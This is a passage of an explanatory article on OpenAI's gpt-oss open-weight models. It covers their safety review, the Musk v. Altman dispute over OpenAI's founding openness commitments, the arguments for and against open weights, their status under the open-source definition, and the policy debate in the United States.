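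They also warned that if developers judge a model only against those already available, a series of open models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a big step. They therefore argued that developers should also consider absolute risk.

OpenAI showed a draft to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones, for example by adding a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. It turned down three urgent requests:

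- The reviewers wanted stronger supporting software across all the tests, to draw out more of the model's ability. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain.
- They wanted OpenAI to stop counting ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, towards its risk threshold, because it covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap.
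- They wanted a comparison of how much open and closed models help once refusals count as failures. OpenAI thought this would tell it little, because closed models rarely refused the harmless questions that made up most of the tests.

The objection to ProtocolQA matters most because laboratory troubleshooting was the main area where gpt-oss fell short of the threshold. If ProtocolQA measures real troubleshooting poorly, the model's low score is less reassuring. But OpenAI's conclusion did not rest on ProtocolQA alone, because gpt-oss also scored below the experts on the new troubleshooting test, which used unpublished procedures.

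### Comparison with the earlier plans

gpt-oss resembled the model in Altman's 2022 email to the board in being weaker than OpenAI's best. The gap was much smaller, though. In 2022 Altman wanted only to match the ageing GPT-3. In 2025 OpenAI gave away a model that nearly matched o4-mini, which it had launched less than four months earlier. It could better afford to do this because GPT-5 was about to appear, and did so two days after gpt-oss. Reuters' version of the May 2023 report, in which the open model was unlikely to compete with GPT, fits gpt-oss only if "GPT" means the best model and not the cheaper ones that OpenAI also sold.

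In the 2022 plan, Altman wanted a model that could run on consumer machines. gpt-oss-20b can, but gpt-oss-120b needs a data-centre chip. The public accounts of the May 2023 report do not mention hardware.

The stated purpose changed more. In 2022 Altman had wanted to hold back competitors. In 2025 he told reporters he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) linked the models to OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps allied governments build AI infrastructure. Helen Toner, the former board member, thought open models could bring this kind of influence, saying in Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025) that they "buy a lot of goodwill". But the 2022 email was private and the 2025 statements were public, so the difference may partly reflect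 the audience, and OpenAI could have had both motives each time.

OpenAI's rivals also changed, from Stability AI in 2022 to Meta in 2023 and Chinese companies in 2025. Altman had originally hoped to release first, but by 2025 OpenAI was responding to models that developers already had.

gpt-oss was not the model that The Information described in May 2023. Its training data runs to June 2024, and OpenAI trained it with methods like those it used for o3, a much later model. Altman was also still asking the public what kind of model to build in February 2025. OpenAI may have kept the idea of an open model alive since 2022, but it built this one afresh.

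### Later open-weight models

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models fine-tuned from the two gpt-oss models for content moderation. A developer supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model classifies whether the text breaks the policy and outputs its reasoning. A website could use this to check posts against its own rules, and change those rules without retraining the model. OpenAI did not offer gpt-oss-safeguard as a replacement for gpt-oss.

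OpenAI does not appear to have released a general successor to gpt-oss by December 2026. In spring 2026, a user on OpenAI's forum was still proposing a design for a "GPT-OSS-2" in the thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. In August, OpenAI used gpt-oss-120b to measure the speed of its own new chip, as it described in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), a study from the same month, covered 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and other recent releases. The only OpenAI models among them were the two gpt-oss models.

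Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in September 2026 that a major American lab, which he did not name, had just returned to open weights. It was probably not OpenAI, whose research site lists several GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models released between July and early November but no open-weight model. In July, OpenAI was also warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

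## The dispute over whether OpenAI should be open

### The founding promises

OpenAI's early documents are better evidence that it promised to be open than its name, which people who accuse it of breaking that promise often cite first. In its announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) wrote that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. Three days earlier, it had filed its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that sets out a corporation's purpose, in which it undertook to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI included a copy in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's charity regulator, and wrote on the form that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly as it went along.

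These commitments were real, but words such as "encourage", "seek" and "when applicable" left most decisions to OpenAI, and the founders did not promise to release any particular model. Still, a donor or researcher who read the commitments in 2015 would have expected OpenAI to publish most of its work, which it no longer did by the time of GPT-4.

OpenAI replies that its founders, including Elon Musk, always expected it to become less open. The online collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains their emails. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that they would keep discussing which work to open-source, and Musk agreed. That November Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

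The most important exchange took place on 2 January 2016, when Musk forwarded his co-founders a blog post someone had sent him, which argued that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. Sutskever replied that the post concerned a "hard takeoff", in which an AI suddenly becomes far more capable. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, he argued, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

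When Musk sued in 2024, OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange to argue that he had known the mission did not require it to open-source artificial general intelligence. But in the main text of its reply, OpenAI ended the quotation just before a parenthesis in which Sutskever called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". The omitted words make OpenAI look worse, because they confirm that its leaders meant to share everything for a while and suggest that they valued openness partly as a way to attract researchers, who had not seen the email when they joined.

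The exchange is strong evidence against Musk, who agreed to it, but weaker evidence against everyone else. OpenAI gave the public some warning. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted a reply to a *Wired* fact-checker saying that OpenAI was giving away its research for now but might later hold back something dangerous. Musk approved the reply. In its 2018 Charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

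All these warnings were about danger, however, so they are a better reason to withhold a model that could help someone cause great harm than to withhold GPT-3. By 2022, Altman himself saw little risk in releasing a model of that class.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June and filed another in federal court in August. Only two of his claims against OpenAI, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, remained when the jury reached its verdict. A charitable trust is a legal arrangement in which the holder of money or property must use it for a stated charitable purpose. Musk said his $38 million in donations had created one.

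Musk's claim concerned openness as well as profit. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed it to go to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reports that she called the evidence unclear, but described two conditions Musk said he had attached to his gifts, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a non-profit. She considered both consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission. Her ruling did not establish that OpenAI had accepted the conditions.

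Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source OpenAI's technology as its founding charter required, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, had said in his opening statement that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Savitt was probably right, but Musk's case did not need a promise that broad. The 2015 certificate committed OpenAI to trying to open-source some of its technology.

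OpenAI's better argument was that it had publicly withdrawn that undertaking. In a motion to the court, OpenAI (2025) quoted both versions of its certificate. An amendment filed in April 2020 replaced the phrase about open source with a commitment to "seek to distribute" the technology for the public benefit when applicable. About two months later, OpenAI launched its GPT-3 API, which distributed the technology by selling access to it. The mission statements that Willison compared show a similar change of emphasis. OpenAI had earlier wanted to help the world build safe AI, but in the 2021 version it aimed to develop and deploy safe AI itself.

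KTVU's report of the closing arguments dated the amendment to 2022, but OpenAI's motion, which is the better source, dates it to April 2020. The date matters because OpenAI argued that Musk, who sued in August 2024, was too late to claim for harm before August 2021, according to The Durango Herald. The April 2020 date puts the amendment well before that cutoff instead of after it. The amendment does not settle whether OpenAI was free to drop the commitment for money that donors had already given.

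Musk had also complained publicly before the cut-off. In September 2020, after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, he posted that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. A lawyer confronted him with the post at trial, according to The Mendocino Voice. The post supports Musk's view of what OpenAI had become, but it also shows that he held that view almost four years before he sued in federal court.

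Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, asked why Musk had launched xAI as a for-profit in 2023 if he really believed that advanced AI belonged in an open-source non-profit. xAI has released some weights, publishing those of Grok-1 in March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk's first lawsuit, and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it already had a newer model on sale. OpenAI followed a similar policy with gpt-oss that month. Musk's conduct at xAI makes his complaint look less sincere, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI promised in 2015.

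On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide what OpenAI had promised. No court has ruled that OpenAI was free to abandon its open-source commitment, or that it broke one.

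Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge expected him to struggle, saying that the timing was a question of fact and that substantial evidence supported the jury, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings. Musk had asked for damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the for-profit structure, none of which would have required OpenAI to release a model.

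### Safety, competition and the case for open weights

OpenAI may have had good reasons to change its mind about what it promised in 2015. In its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and design, the hardware and computing power behind it, how its training data was constructed, and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

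Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition was a more pressing reason than safety. He said that GPT-4 had taken almost everyone at OpenAI a long time to build, and that many companies wanted to do the same. But he expected safety to become the stronger reason as models grew more powerful, and predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

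Competition is an understandable reason for a company to keep secrets, but it gives the public little reason to approve of the secrecy. The safety argument deserves more weight, and it has become stronger since 2023. In September 2026 OpenAI found that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which is above the High level that fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did not reach in 2025. OpenAI can block attackers who use Astra through its products, but it could not block them if it published the weights.

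One reason to doubt the safety argument is that OpenAI has been too cautious before. In February 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2 because people might use it to produce misleading text. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 was tiny by later standards, so this is weak evidence about Astra, but it helps explain why developers distrust such warnings. The safety argument also doesn't cover everything OpenAI kept secret about GPT-4. Knowing how many weights a model has does not let anyone run it. Such details could help another company build a similar model, but that is mostly a concern about competition.

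Supporters of open weights also point to benefits that an API cannot fully provide. Researchers with the weights can study a model's internal calculations, retrain it to see what it can do when it doesn't refuse, and repeat the experiment years later. An API gives them mainly the model's answers, and only until the company retires the model. For example, OpenAI did the worst-case study of gpt-oss itself, but an outside laboratory with enough computing power could now check it.

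Privacy is another benefit, since a hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. But the hospital then has to secure the system itself, while makers of closed models usually supply security certifications with the service. In a survey that Mozilla published in September 2026, 26% of about 1,400 developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge, and 27% named computing costs. Developers were also 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into production than closed ones.

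The evidence on competition is stronger. The best open model in Mozilla's comparison was three points behind the closed leader on a general index and cost 60% as much. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights. OpenRouter's customers like to compare and switch models, so they are hardly typical, but their usage shows that many developers will choose an open model when switching is easy.

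Open weights also protect customers against their supplier. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Its customers could look for another company to run the same weights. An OpenAI customer facing a price rise has to pay it or change models, which may mean rebuilding and retesting their software. Mozilla has an interest in this argument because it campaigns for open technology, but the point about switching does not depend on its figures.

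Most of these benefits come from models that are good enough for ordinary work, while the worst risks come from the most capable ones. Companies could therefore compromise by releasing modest models and keeping dangerous ones closed, which is roughly what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But this compromise may not last long. If open models are about four months behind, and if the same gap applies to cybersecurity, an open model could match Astra's September abilities early in 2027. OpenAI's restraint would then have given others a few months to fix weaknesses in their software. That could be valuable, but it is much less than Sutskever seemed to have in mind.

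### Is gpt-oss open source?

Some critics accept that OpenAI released useful models in 2025 but object to calling them open source. The usual standard is the Open Source AI Definition, adopted in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under it, people must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data.

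| OSI requirement | What OpenAI provided with gpt-oss | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to use | Apache 2.0 licence, with a short usage policy requiring users to obey the law | Largely |
| Freedom to study | Weights and design open to inspection, but not the data or full training process | Partly |
| Freedom to modify | Permission and practical means to fine-tune, but not to repeat the original training | Partly |
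| Freedom to share | Permission to pass on original or altered versions | Yes |
| Weights under open terms | Final weights under Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Code to train and run the system | Code for running the models and splitting text into tokens, but no training code | Partly |
| Information about training data | A general description | No |

gpt-oss therefore fails the definition, and the failure over data is the clearest. The OSI does not require a developer to publish the data itself, which may be private or under copyright. But the developer must describe where all of it came from and how they selected and processed it, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must also list the data that others can obtain. OpenAI described its data only in broad terms, such as its emphasis on science and programming. It has not said that copyright was the reason,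 but it was defending several copyright lawsuits at the time, and a full list of sources could have helped the people suing it.

OpenAI can fairly answer that it did not claim to meet the standard, since its announcement and model card consistently described the models as "open-weight". The complaint is fair against the name gpt-oss, because "OSS" normally stands for open-source software, and against the many news outlets that called the models open-source.

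The missing parts matter little to a company that wants to run gpt-oss on its own documents. They matter more to scientists, because without the data nobody outside OpenAI can properly check whether the models saw test questions during training, or trace a bias to its source.

OpenAI was not unusual in this. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the OSI asks for. (The ten-point list it printed beside this result is the OSI's older definition for software, which does not mention training data, but the finding still stands.) Full release is possible, though. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, pointed to a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code, although it used public supercomputers and had no chatbot business to protect.

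### The debate in Washington

US policy had favoured open weights before 2026. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting them, but said the government should monitor the risks and be ready to act. A year later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to develop open models, partly so that people in other countries would build on American technology. OpenAI gave much the same reason when it released gpt-oss the following month.

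By the summer of 2026 some people in Washington wanted restrictions. Krikorian wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" in the six weeks before Mozilla's September report. He did not name the proposal or say who rejected it. It could have been a formal bill or order, or just an idea that officials discussed and dropped, which affects how likely it is to return.

OpenAI's role in this is only partly clear. Anthropic, a rival that also sells closed models, was taking a similar position when OpenAI gave the July warnings that Axios reported. Those warnings could be consistent with the licences for highly capable models that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023, and were not necessarily a request for a ban. Open models were far weaker than OpenAI's best in 2023. They are now close behind, so a threshold based on capability would affect many more of them.

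OpenAI also has a commercial interest in such rules, since free models compete with its API. The 2022 email to the board shows that its leaders once considered using an open release to hurt competitors, so it is reasonable to ask whether they now see regulation as another way to do that. But a rule can be sensible even if a company profits from it, and Astra's cybersecurity result gives OpenAI a better safety argument than it had in 2022 or 2023.

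A ban would also be hard to apply where it mattered most. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese developers made seven of those eight. The United States could stop its own companies from publishing weights, and perhaps from hosting Chinese models, but it could not recall the copies that people already have.
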